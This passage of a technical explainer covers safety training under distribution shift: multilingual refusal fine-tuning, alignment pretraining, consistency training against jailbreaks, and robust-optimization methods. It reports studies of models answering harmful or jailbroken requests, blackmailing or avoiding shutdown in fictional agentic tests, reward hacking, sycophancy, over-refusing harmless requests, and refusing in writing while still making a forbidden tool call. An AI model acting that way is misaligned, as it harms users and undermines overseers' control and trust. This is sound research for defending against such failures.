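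The smaller model did slightly better in low-resource languages when trained on English data alone than when trained on all twelve languages. But after English-only training it often answered in the wrong language. The share of replies in the user's language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian.

Carry-over also depends on the language of the training data. The smaller model's attack success rate in English was 1.1% after training on French alone and 35% after training on Latvian alone.

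Every RefusEU request is harmful and every preferred answer is a refusal, so a model that refused everything would fit the data perfectly. Average scores on a multilingual knowledge test fell by less than half a point, which rules out the worst damage. But multiple-choice questions seldom sound dangerous, so the test is a poor measure of unnecessary refusals.

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, added harmless requests as well and covered many more languages. Language models often refuse to translate harmful requests, so they built their data from templates:

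1. A model finds the words that make an English request harmful and replaces them with labeled blanks, such as one for an illicit substance.
2. It translates the template, which is now harmless.
3. It fills the blanks in the target language with harmful words, harmless ones, or the names of local groups and institutions.
4. A second model checks the results.

This process turned 2,500 English requests into more than a million prompts in 44 languages. The researchers fine-tuned models on responses to some of these prompts, together with general instructions, then trained the models on preferences between the models' own answers. The test used different requests in 60 languages, 16 of which were missing from the added training data.

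| Model | Attack success, training languages | Attack success, 16 other languages | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% | 10.3% → 6.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% | 2.7% → 19.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% | 4.5% → 5.3% |

(The last column averages over all languages except English.)

These gains are large, and on average they extend to languages with no examples in the added data, though the models' original safety training may have included some of those languages. The gains were weaker in some languages missing from the added data. In Apertus, the attack success rate fell only from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu and from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa.

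In Yoruba, one of the training languages, the share of harmful requests that Apertus answered fell from 26.7% to 1.2%, but the share of harmless requests it refused rose from 0% to 27.3%. The exact size of that rise is uncertain because, in at least one language, the measure of refused harmless requests rests on fewer than 30 scored answers. The problem isn't limited to one model, since Llama's refusals of harmless requests in Yoruba also rose, from 0% to 14.7%.

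Scores on a set of school math word problems also fell, from 84.0% to 68.5% for Llama and from 63.3% to 51.4% for Apertus. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the quality of the general instructions in the mix contributed to the drop.

### Practice environments for agents

For agentic tasks, developers can build simulated environments and vary the details at random, which produces situations that translating existing chats can't, such as a failed bank transfer. Suppose that when an assistant handles transfers in real use, the approval record is missing in 1% of tasks and the transfer fails in 1%. If the two are independent, they occur together in about one of every 10,000 tasks. Developers can set the simulator to make each happen independently half the time, so that the assistant meets the combination in about a quarter of its practice tasks.

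Randomization varies only what the designers thought to vary. If every approval record in the simulator is genuine, the assistant gets no practice with forged ones. (An algorithm can also search for environments in which an agent falls far short of the best possible result, an approach that a later section discusses.)

Another option is to have a language model write complete records of tool use. *MidTool* (2026) does this from documents and descriptions of tools, and mixes in runs from synthetic environments, to teach tool use in general. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) points out that in early work of this kind, records written by a stronger model cover too few of the situations that the trained model's own choices lead to. If the stronger model never loses track of an invoice, its records won't show how to recover from that mistake. In a simulator, the assistant makes its own mistakes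 and can learn from them.

Adding tool definitions to training data may help even when the model has no reason to use the tools. Kutasov and colleagues added tool definitions and more varied instructions to chat exercises in which Claude had to refuse harmful requests. The tools were never useful, and the users' requests stayed the same. Claude's behavior in agentic tests improved somewhat faster than with the original exercises. Because the instructions changed along with the tools, it isn't clear how much each contributed.

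### Teaching reasons and describing good conduct

Kutasov and colleagues think the chats about users' ethical dilemmas improved Claude's conduct in agentic tests mostly because of the reasons Claude gave in them. Training on examples of good behavior in situations much like the tests had left the misbehavior rate at 15%, while examples that also discussed the ethics of the choice lowered it to about 3%. The actions were acceptable in both sets, so the quality of the explanations probably made the difference.

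Training on 85 million tokens of these examples lowered the rate to about 1%, but the dilemma chats achieved the same with 3 million. The model trained on the chats also did better in a broader automated test of its conduct. Training on examples close to a test can therefore lower the measured rate without fixing much else, and it makes the test less useful for finding problems.

Training on documents can improve a model's behavior without any chat demonstrations. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on synthetic texts about Claude's written principles and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The rate of blackmail in a fictional agentic test fell from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail and many described ordinary difficult conversations. The improvement from such documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning.

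In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea from the start of pretraining. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, and for some of them, synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs made up about 1% of the text. Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding a shutdown. Adding the documents lowered the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on questions with no matching documents. After identical fine-tuning, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Average scores on general benchmarks were 2 to 4 points lower for models trained with the documents.

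Every question was a single choice between two written options. The models were too weak for long tasks with tools, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect would occur in agents. Kutasov and colleagues' tests involve agents, but the agents are fictional and the tests cover a few kinds of situation.

A third group, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), got weaker results in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a charter of seven rules for choosing the crews of trading ships, trained models on documents about all seven, then fine-tuned them on examples that needed only five. Models followed those five almost perfectly with or without the documents. On the other two rules, GLM-4.5-Air's compliance was 53% with the documents and 19% without them, while Gemma 3 27B's was 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced worked examples of these two rules in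 the documents with general descriptions.

The results may differ partly because of the training that followed the documents. In another of Baines and colleagues' experiments, the fine-tuning examples fit both the charter and a rival goal of maximizing profit. The documents had a large effect on which goal the model followed, but a much smaller one when reinforcement learning replaced the examples (8 percentage points instead of 34 in one model). The reward in that task didn't favor the charter over profit, whereas Kutasov and colleagues' reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior, which their documents also encouraged. Another possible reason is that pretraining text contains less support for an invented shipping charter than for widely shared ideas about honesty and harm.

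### When the added data mislead

In the profit experiment, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 90% of the time after fine-tuning on 8,192 examples that fit both goals. Then Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of them, or 2%, with examples in which the crew that maximized profit broke the charter but was still the correct answer. The model now followed the charter 13% of the time. In conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

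So a few errors can do a lot of damage if they are systematic. For example, a translation system that regularly turned "without the client's approval" into "with the client's approval" would make the Yoruba data show refusals of permitted transfers. Scattered errors do less harm. If a tenth of the refusals for one kind of request wrongly became helpful answers, and the model couldn't distinguish those requests from the rest, it would minimize its loss by giving refusal a probability of 90%.

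Checks can find some of these problems. RefusEU inspected 1,200 preferred answers and found all of them to be valid refusals. People who checked a sample of Neuwinger and colleagues' data agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. Some requests still sounded dangerous after the harmful words were gone. The measured rates of unnecessary refusal may therefore be too high, and some training examples may have taught models to answer requests they should have handled more carefully.

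Synthetic requests can be unrealistic even when their labels are correct. A translated request usually keeps the people and organizations of the English original. When Neuwinger and colleagues replaced these with local ones and left the rest of the wording unchanged, models gave harmful answers about as often, but fewer than half of the harmful behaviors that models produced in either version appeared in both. Testing only translations would have missed many failures. Their prompts were also single messages, whereas a real user might build up to the same request over ten messages, omit Yoruba tone marks, or switch to English halfway through.

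Combinations of languages and tasks are easy to overlook. If the company adds Yoruba chats and English payment tasks, its data still contain no payment tasks in Yoruba. A program can generate examples for all 3,000 pairs of 60 languages and 50 tools if someone asks for them, but nobody can ask for examples of a tool that a bank hasn't yet invented or a fraud that no one has tried.

### How much the new examples should count

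In the augmented loss, the transformation determines which situations appear and $\lambda$ determines how much they count, so setting $\lambda$ is reweighting. The company could give its 1,000 translations half of the total weight instead of their natural share of 9%, but it couldn't do this without first making the translations.

Neuwinger and colleagues did both. The table compares how many examples of some types they had with how much weight they gave those examples when fine-tuning Apertus.

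| Type of example | Share of examples | Share of training signal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests without a jailbreak | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| Harmless counterparts without a jailbreak | 1.0% | 4.5% |
| Short harmless requests | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| General instructions | 81.9% | 73.5% |

The researchers added the short harmless requests because almost every short request in the safety data had ended in a refusal. A model could have learned to refuse anything brief, and no weighting of the existing examples would have reliably corrected that. A higher weight then made the new requests count for almost three times their share of the data.

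Reweighting doesn't add variety, however. If the company has 100 Yoruba translations and counts each one ten times, they have as much influence as 1,000 translations would, but the assistant still sees only 100 different requests. Generated data can have the same weakness on a larger scale. Neuwinger and colleagues derived all their prompts from the same 2,500 requests, and found that filling each template more than five times brought little further benefit.

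Tice and colleagues' experiment allows a rough comparison of reweighting and augmentation. In one version, they filtered out most pretraining text about AI, which amounts to giving those documents a weight of zero. The share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 31%, compared with 9% when they added documents about good behavior. The filter removed neutral and favorable texts along with the bad ones, so a finer choice of weights might have done better, but reweighting couldn't have supplied examples of good conduct that the collection lacked.

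Group DRO can set the weights automatically once Yoruba is one of the groups. For the assistant that is unsafe in Yoruba, the worst-group loss is then 2 instead of 0.9, so training concentrates on Yoruba until another language has a higher loss. This works badly if the translations contain errors. If a tenth of the responses are wrong and the assistant can't tell which, its average loss on those requests can't fall below 0.33. If its loss on Swahili has fallen to 0.2, group DRO will keep moving weight to Yoruba, even though the remaining loss there comes from translation errors. Before raising the weight, the company should have a Yoruba speaker read some of the examples with the highest loss.

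## Training for what stays the same across environments

Augmentation works only if someone can produce examples of the missing situations, but invariance methods need no new examples. The developer sorts the existing examples into environments, such as hospitals, countries or years, and training favors relationships between input and correct output that hold in all of them. The approach relies on these relationships also holding in new environments, even where the inputs lie outside the training support.

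Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, illustrate the idea with a small system of equations. In farming terms, rainfall $X_1$ affects the harvest $Y$, and the harvest affects how many trucks $X_2$ the farm hires:

$$Y = X_1 + \varepsilon, \qquad X_2 = Y + \nu$$

Rainfall and $\varepsilon$, the other influences on the harvest, each have a variance of 10 in one region and 20 in another. The variance of $\nu$ is 1 in both. The best linear forecast of the harvest from trucks and rainfall gives trucks a weight of 0.91 in the first region and 0.95 in the second, which leaves 0.09 and 0.05 for rainfall. If the forecast uses rainfall alone, its best weight is 1 in both regions.

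Reweighting the two regions can only move the weight on trucks between 0.91 and 0.95. Minimizing the worse of the two losses doesn't help either, because it amounts to minimizing some weighted average of them, as Arjovsky and colleagues prove. If the government in a new region assigned every farm a thousand trucks, the forecast that uses trucks would be badly wrong. The rainfall forecast would be as good as ever, even though no training farm had that many trucks. But if rainfall went beyond its range in the training data, the rainfall forecast would also depend on the relationship staying linear.

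### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) splits a model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns an input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into an output. It looks for features on which one classifier is the best possible in every environment $e$:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e$$

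Arjovsky and colleagues tested this on images of colored digits. The task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, but a quarter of the labels are wrong, so a model that relies on shape can be right at most 75% of the time. Color matches the label on 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment.

A model that relies on color should be 80% confident in one training environment and 90% confident in the other, so no single color-based classifier is optimal in both. A model that relies on shape should be 75% confident in both.

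Solving the constrained problem directly is difficult, so in practice IRM uses a penalty. It multiplies the model's output score by a number $w$, fixed at 1, and measures whether changing that number would lower the loss in any environment:

$$\min_\Phi \sum_e \Big[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda\, \big\|\nabla_{w}\, R_e(w \cdot \Phi)\big|_{w=1}\big\|^2 \Big]$$

A color-based model that is always 85% confident is overconfident in the first environment and underconfident in the second, so its gradients are about 0.087 and −0.087. The shape-based model has zero gradient in both. The color-based model still has the lower ordinary loss, 0.85 summed over the two environments compared with 1.12, so the shape-based model scores better only if $\lambda$ is above about 19.

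On the test images, IRM reached 66.9% accuracy and ERM 17.1%. Every combination of digit, color and label in the test also occurs in training, so the test stays inside the training support. A developer who knew that color was the problem could group the images by color and label, and group DRO would cover the reversed colors. IRM needs only the environment labels, which is useful when nobody knows which feature is misleading.

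### Negative weights

Group DRO with environments as groups guards against every mixture of them, with weights between 0 and 1. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, allow the weights to be negative:

$$\min_f \; \max_{q} \sum_e q_e R_e(f), \qquad \sum_e q_e = 1, \quad q_e \ge q_{\min}$$

Setting $q_{\min}$ to 0 gives group DRO. With two environments and a negative $q_{\min}$, the objective equals the larger loss plus $|q_{\min}|$ times the difference between the losses, so it penalizes a model whose performance varies between the two environments.

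In the colored-digit example, mixtures of the two training environments have colors that agree with the label between 80% and 90% of the time. Allowing negative weights extends this range. Weights of 8 and −7 still sum to 1, and they give $8 \times 80\% - 7 \times 90\% = 10\%$, the rate of agreement in the test environment. Applying the same weights to a model's errors in the two training environments gives its test error.

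| Model | Error where color agrees 80% | Error where color agrees 90% | Worst error over mixtures | 8 × first − 7 × second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes by color | 20% | 10% | 20% | 90% |
| Goes by shape | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Group DRO selects the color-based model, while risk extrapolation with $q_{\min} = -7$ selects the shape-based one. The calculation is exact because the test environment is a linear extrapolation of the two training environments. More extreme weights soon imply impossible percentages. With weights of 10 and −9, for example, color would agree with the label −10% of the time.

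Blue digits have zero probability in both training environments, so they also have zero probability in any weighted combination of the two, even if some weights are negative. The uncertainty set is therefore still support-restricted.

In practice, Krueger and colleagues found it more stable to penalize the variance of the losses:

$$\sum_e R_e(f) + \beta \operatorname{Var}\big(R_1(f), \dots, R_m(f)\big)$$

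This version reached 68.7% on the reversed colors, compared with 22.3% for group DRO over the environments, though the settings behind some of the results were tuned on test data. A model trained this way can also make its losses more equal by getting worse where it does well. If labeling errors kept the company's Swahili loss from falling below 0.5, a large $\beta$ would push the English loss up toward 0.5. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and their method did poorly in tests where some data were inherently noisier.

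### How many environments are enough?

IRM and risk extrapolation compute their objectives only from the model's outputs on training inputs. If the company treats English, French and Swahili as three environments, the two assistants that differ only in Yoruba have the same losses and gradients in all three, so either method gives them the same score. Arjovsky and colleagues write that, without prior knowledge, there is no reason to expect a predictor to generalize outside the combined support of its training environments.

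*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that methods such as invariant risk minimization (IRM) can fail even when an invariant relationship exists. In the paper's model, some features have a fixed relationship with the label, while $d_e$ environmental features have a relationship with it that varies across environments. In the linear case, IRM's optimal solution is the ideal invariant predictor only when there are more than $d_e$ training environments.

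An example with two environmental features shows why. Suppose brightness and contrast average 3 and 1 in photographs of waterbirds from one environment and 1 and 3 in those from another, with the signs reversed for landbirds. The sum of the two features then averages 4 for waterbirds and −4 for landbirds in both environments. If the features are equally noisy everywhere, the same classifier on that sum is optimal in both, so the sum passes IRM's test just as bird shape does. A third environment where both features average 1 for waterbirds would rule it out, because the sum would average 2 there.

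Three languages are unlikely to be enough, because languages differ in script, word order, politeness, sentence length and much else. The colored digits have two training environments but only one misleading feature. Krueger and colleagues' guarantee for linear models is also demanding, since it requires three different interventions on every input variable.

In the nonlinear case, training on many environments may not help unless they roughly cover the possible ones. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only invariant features on inputs close to the training environments and uses ERM's solution on all other inputs. With 200 environmental features, one version uses ERM's solution on at most about one training input in 70 billion, so its IRM penalty is almost zero. In an environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves like ERM on nearly every input. If the misleading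 correlations are strongly reversed there, it is wrong about 97% of the time.

The proof shows that such a predictor can get a nearly perfect score, but not that training would find one. A network might well learn the simpler rule of using the invariant features everywhere.

### The record on benchmarks

In practice, the methods have seldom beaten ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues report these accuracies on four DomainBed datasets, where the test environments do not appear in the training data.

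| Dataset | ERM | IRM | Risk extrapolation (variance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored digits | 52.0% | 51.8% | 52.1% |
| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 77.4% | 78.1% | 77.9% |
| PACS (photographs, art, cartoons, sketches) | 85.7% | 84.4% | 85.8% |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects) | 67.5% | 66.6% | 66.7% |

The large advantage on colored digits has disappeared. One likely reason is that the settings here were chosen on data from the training environments, where a model that relies on color looks better than one that doesn't.

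Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, offer a partial defense of IRM, risk extrapolation and group DRO. They prove that wrong labels make ERM more dependent on misleading features in large linear models. Such a model can fit every training example by learning either the true rule or a misleading one and memorizing the exceptions. The misleading rule is often simpler but has more exceptions. Wrong labels add exceptions to both rules and shrink the true rule's advantage. These methods resist this effect, and they can do better than ERM on synthetic data with many wrong labels and a strong misleading correlation.

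The colored digits have both misleading correlations and wrong labels. But on real datasets with pretrained models, Qiao and Low found no clear evidence that methods that train for what stays the same across environments beat standard training (empirical risk minimization, or ERM), even after adding wrong labels. They suspect that misleading correlations do less damage in practice than in the examples built to demonstrate them.

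### The same answer to every version of a prompt

IRM searches for invariances that nobody has specified. A developer who already knows one can train for it directly. For language models, researchers call this consistency training, and its simplest form works as follows:

1. Take a plain prompt $x_0$ and write altered versions of it, for example by adding a role-play story.
2. Record the model's own response $y$ to the plain prompt.
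3. Fine-tune the model to give that response to the altered versions.

*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) writes the loss as

$$-\sum_{x \ne x_0} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. Unlike the objectives of IRM and risk extrapolation, this loss depends on what the model does with the altered prompts, so there is a training signal for them. It is a kind of data augmentation in which the model supplies the answers.

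Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied consistency training to harmful requests that a model refused when stated plainly but answered when wrapped in a jailbreak. Training on about a thousand examples lowered the attack success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash on one test set from 67.8% to 2.9%. The test set included some jailbreaks missing from the training data.

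Irpan and colleagues also tried matching the model's internal activity on the two versions of a prompt instead of its responses. Averaged over two test sets, attacks succeeded 38.1% of the time with this method, compared with 5.7% when matching responses. But the model answered more of the harmless requests that look harmful, 88.3% compared with 75.5%. They expect that adding examples of such requests with normal answers would reduce unnecessary refusals.

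The effect can extend to alterations that training didn't include. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts that list harmless facts about a person, such as Hitler, until the model starts to speak as that person. After training on 200 examples about Hitler, mixed with ordinary instructions, Gemma 3 27B stopped adopting any of the 44 identities tested, 43 of which were not in the training examples. But results depend on what the training matches. Training that matched the model's responses nearly eliminated its expressions of frustration when users kept rejecting its answers, while all three methods that matched its internal activity made them more common.

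Consistency training also copies the model's faults. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied seven methods to 108 models they had fine-tuned to misbehave. The methods generally reduced reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. But only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method, reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong.

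Some of these methods sample several responses and train on the highest-scoring one, such as the one the model is most confident in. Africa and Mani prove that this increases misbehavior if higher-scoring responses are more likely to be bad. Suppose 40% of a model's responses flatter the user, and these always score higher than the rest. The highest-scoring of three responses then flatters the user $1 - 0.6^3 \approx 78\%$ of the time. If flattering responses always score lower than the rest, the rate is $0.4^3 \approx 6\%$.

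Irpan and colleagues did reduce sycophancy, but they kept only prompts whose plain versions the model handled well. Africa and Mani's models had been trained to misbehave, which may explain the different results.

### From four languages to ten

A translation is also an altered version of a prompt. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* uses two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. The teacher gets a harmful request in a language such as Bengali, together with its English version and an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali. The student gets only the Bengali request. Training moves the student's next-token probabilities toward the teacher's, so nobody has to write Bengali refusals.

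The training requests were in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and the tests covered ten languages. The table gives attack success rates in the six languages not used in training, for the version that trains on the student's own responses.

| Language | Llama 3 8B, before | Llama 3 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | Llama 3 8B, self-distillation | Qwen3-8B, before | Qwen3-8B, self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
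| Italian | 22.5% | 3.5% | 1.3% | 14.0% | 1.9% |
| Vietnamese | 13.7% | 2.9% | 1.6% | 10.5% | 1.0% |
| Korean | 17.5% | 4.8% | 1.3% | 13.3% | 2.2% |
| Thai | 10.8% | 0.6% | 1.9% | 9.5% | 1.9% |
| Swahili | 69.5% | 50.8% | 4.1% | 94.9% | 67.6% |
| Javanese | 39.4% | 6.4% | 5.1% | 19.7% | 16.8% |

The Swahili result for Llama is notable because ordinary fine-tuning left about half of the attacks successful. Qwen's Swahili figures overstate how often it gave unsafe replies, since invalid replies also count as successful attacks. In the version that trains on the teacher's responses, Qwen's rate was 63.8%, of which 57.1 points were invalid replies and 6.7 were unsafe ones. Its rates of 95% before training and 96% after ordinary fine-tuning probably include many invalid replies too.

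But Javanese improved little in Qwen. The training loss doesn't measure behavior in any of the six languages, so their gains carried over from what it does measure and may not appear in a different model or language.

The method also reweights tokens, giving more weight to those where the teacher's prediction is confident and the student's differs. For Llama, self-distillation without these weights lowered the average attack success rate over all ten languages from 21.2% to 3.3%, and adding the weights lowered it to 2.0%. Most of the reduction therefore came from the comparison between languages.

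Llama's scores on general knowledge and math tests didn't fall. Because the training requests were harmful, it may now refuse harmless requests more often, which these tests don't measure.

The teacher has to stay reliable. When the researchers let Qwen's teacher gradually copy the student, the average attack success rate rose from 21.7% before training to 35.5% at the fastest copying rate. With a fixed teacher, it fell to 10.0%.

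### Which differences should not matter

Consistency training requires the developer to supply plain prompts on which the model already behaves well and a list of changes that shouldn't affect its response. If the list is right and the changes barely affect the model's responses, it is guaranteed to behave almost as well on the changed prompts. Suppose the company's assistant refuses 95% of harmful requests in English, and translating them into Yoruba changes its probability of refusing by at most 3 percentage points on average. It then refuses at least 92% of the translated requests. As with augmentation, this result extends to real Yoruba users only if the translations resemble what they write.

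Translation suits this approach because the language of a request rarely changes whether the assistant should help. The company can leave out the exceptions, such as questions about national law.

Tool access changes the right response much more often, as with the $40,000 supplier payment described earlier. If the company used the chat refusal as the target for the same request with a payment tool, the assistant would learn to decline even after finding the client's approval. If it instead used an approved payment as the target for every version, the assistant would learn to pay without approval. When half of the requests have approval, either assistant would be wrong half the time.

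A chat refusal is also an incomplete training target because it contains no action for the model to copy. Models sometimes refuse in writing while making the forbidden tool call, and training on the written refusal alone might not stop them from making it.

The company can still use consistency training for details of a payment task that are irrelevant to the decision. The assistant should make the same decision whether the employee writes in English or Yoruba, and whether the invoice lists the date before or after the amount. But someone who knows the payment system has to check that each detail is irrelevant. Even the label on a reference number can matter if the bank's software uses it to tell an approval number from an invoice number.

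## Adversarial training and uncertainty sets that reach new inputs

Consistency training covers only the changes that a developer thinks to list. Adversarial training instead uses an algorithm, called the adversary, to search for altered inputs on which the current model fails, and then trains the model on them. This method is based on a form of DRO whose uncertainty set can include distributions with inputs that are absent from the training data.

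### The cost of moving probability

KL and chi-square divergence are infinite when a situation is new, but Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move. Let $c(z, z')$ be the cost of moving one unit of probability from situation $z$ to situation $z'$. Then

$$W_c(P,Q) = \inf_{M \in \Pi(P,Q)} \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim M}[c(z,z')]$$

where $\Pi(P,Q)$ contains every plan for turning $P$ into $Q$. The distance is the average cost of the cheapest plan.

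Suppose the harmful requests in the company's safety data all ask for a transfer without the client's approval, half of them for \$1,000 and half for \$2,000. The distance between two requests is the difference in their amounts, in thousands of dollars. Two assistants each have a loss of 0.1 at both amounts, so each refuses about 90% of the time. The first assistant's loss is the same at every amount. The second assistant's loss rises by 1 for each thousand dollars above \$2,000, so at \$3,000 its loss is 1.1 and it refuses 33% of the time.

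Every reweighting of the two amounts gives both assistants a loss of 0.1. Suppose that half of the \$2,000 requests become \$3,000 requests in deployment. A quarter of the probability has moved by one unit, so this deployment is at a Wasserstein distance of 0.25 from the training data. The second assistant's expected loss is then $0.75 \times 0.1 + 0.25 \times 1.1 = 0.35$, and no other distribution within that distance gives it a higher loss. The first assistant's worst-case loss is still 0.1. DRO over a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.25 therefore selects the first assistant, which is the safe one, even though the data contain no request for \$3,000.

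### From the ball to adversarial training

No algorithm can search every distribution in the ball. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, use a dual form that replaces this search with a separate search for each training example. Writing $\ell(z)$ for the current model's loss in situation $z$,

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_c(Q,P)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(z)] = \inf_{\gamma\ge 0}\Big\{\gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\Big[\sup_{z'}\big\{\ell(z') - \gamma\, c(z',z)\big\}\Big]\Big\}$$

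$\gamma$ is a penalty per unit of distance. For the second assistant, if $\gamma$ is below 1, moving an example further always gains more than it adds in penalty, so the expression is infinite. At $\gamma = 1$, moving gains nothing, and the result is $1 \times 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35$, as before.

The same reasoning gives a general guarantee. If the loss never rises by more than $L$ per unit of distance, a penalty of $L$ per unit at least offsets any increase in loss from moving a training point, so the worst-case loss is at most the training loss plus $L\rho$. This bound holds for every deployment distribution in the ball, including those with new inputs.

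Sinha and colleagues fix the price instead of the radius and train as follows:

1. Draw a training example.
2. Change its input in small steps that raise the loss minus the price of the change.
3. Update the model on the changed input, keeping the original correct output.

With the square of the distance as the cost and a price of 2, the second assistant's \$2,000 example moves to \$2,250, where the loss is 0.35. Halving the price doubles the move. The more common form of adversarial training has no price and allows any change $\delta$ up to a fixed size $r$:

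$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_P\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le r} \ell(f(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

A Wasserstein budget applies to the average over all examples, so the adversary can spend it on a few of them.

The second step is easy only if the loss is smooth and the penalty for changing inputs is high, so Sinha and colleagues guarantee only small to moderate robustness. For the widely used ReLU networks, finding the worst change is NP-hard, so a practical search may miss it. Their method also took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training.

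### Which inputs count as close

The company has to choose the cost $c$, and for text the obvious choices work badly. One such choice is the number of changed words. In the request "Pay the supplier without the client's approval", replacing "without" with "with" changes one word and reverses the right response, while translating the request into Yoruba changes all seven words but not the right response. A budget large enough to translate one such request is also large enough to reverse the right response to seven.

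Reversed requests are a problem because the changed input keeps its old label. For supervised learning, Sinha and colleagues don't let the adversary change the correct output, which prevents it from mislabeling examples. But if the adversary changes "without" to "with", the model learns to refuse an approved payment. Adversarial training on images avoids this by keeping the changes too small to affect what a picture shows. However, a new language or tool is more than a small change in pixels or in token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent pieces of text inside a model.

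A larger radius would cover larger shifts, but in every direction. In the payment example, a deployment with only \$3,000 requests is at a distance of 1.5. A ball of that radius also contains a deployment where one request in a thousand is for about \$1.5 million. A model that has to do well on all of these may do worse on ordinary requests. *Sinkhorn Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Control* (2026) points out that when data are scarce, the standard way of choosing a radius, which ensures that the ball probably contains the true distribution, can give one so large that the resulting controllers are too cautious.

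The company could define translation as a small change. The ball would then contain the Yoruba requests, but the adversary would need a translator to find them. The company would also have to decide which requests keep their meaning and correct answer when translated, as it would for data augmentation.

### Sinkhorn sets

With $n$ training examples, the worst case in a Wasserstein ball can sit on as few as $n+1$ points. Few real distributions look like that, so Wang, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, add a term that rewards spreading the probability out:

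$$W_\varepsilon(P,Q) = \inf_{M\in\Pi(P,Q)} \Big\{\mathbb{E}_M[c(z,z')] + \varepsilon\, D_{\text{KL}}(M \,\|\, P\otimes\nu)\Big\}$$

The developer chooses the reference distribution $\nu$, and $P\otimes\nu$ pairs each training example with an independent draw from it. In the worst case, the probability of each example $z$ spreads over new situations $z'$ in proportion to

$$\nu(z')\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\ell(z')-\lambda\, c(z,z')}{\lambda\varepsilon}\Big)$$

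where $\lambda$ is again a price. Let $\nu$ give equal probability to \$1,000, \$2,000, \$3,000, \$4,000 and \$5,000. For the second assistant, with $\lambda = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the probability of a \$2,000 example spreads over the five amounts as 8%, 59%, 22%, 8% and 3%. At the same price, a plain Wasserstein adversary wouldn't move the example at all, because each thousand dollars costs 2 and raises the loss by only 1.

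The worst-case distribution has the same support as $\nu$. This lets a developer rule out absurd inputs, but if $\nu$ contains no Yoruba, no distribution in the Sinkhorn set does either. If $\nu$ is the training distribution, the set is support-restricted.

Wang and colleagues report that Sinkhorn sets gave better results on new data than Wasserstein or KL sets in stock ordering, investment and image classification under attack. *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, 2025) gives algorithms that return both the trained model and the worst-case distribution, which developers can also use for stress tests.

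*Nested Stochastic Gradient Descent for Sinkhorn Distance-Regularized Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Yang, Zhou and Lu, 2025) motivates its method with the example of a face detector whose training images leave out minority groups, but its image experiments test altered pixels instead of missing groups. Under the strongest version of one attack, a small digit classifier trained with a Sinkhorn penalty was 89.5% accurate, compared with 73.0% for ERM and 55.4% for an f-divergence penalty. Under another attack, quadrupling the permitted change left the Sinkhorn model's accuracy at exactly 85.39%, so the larger attacks were evidently no harder than the small ones.

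### Generative models as the adversary

An adversary could also use a generative model, which learns to produce new examples resembling its training data. Wen and Yang (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling*, build an uncertainty set from diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. Their follow-up, *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2026), extends this to other generative models. If $P_\theta$ is the distribution that a generator with parameters $\theta$ produces, the objective is

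$$\min_f \; \max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_\theta}[\ell(z)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\theta) \le \epsilon$$

where $J(\theta)$ measures how badly the generator reconstructs the real training data. A limit on $J$ also limits $D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_\theta)$, apart from terms that don't depend on $\theta$. This is the swapped KL divergence, which stays finite when a distribution includes something new. Training alternates between three steps:

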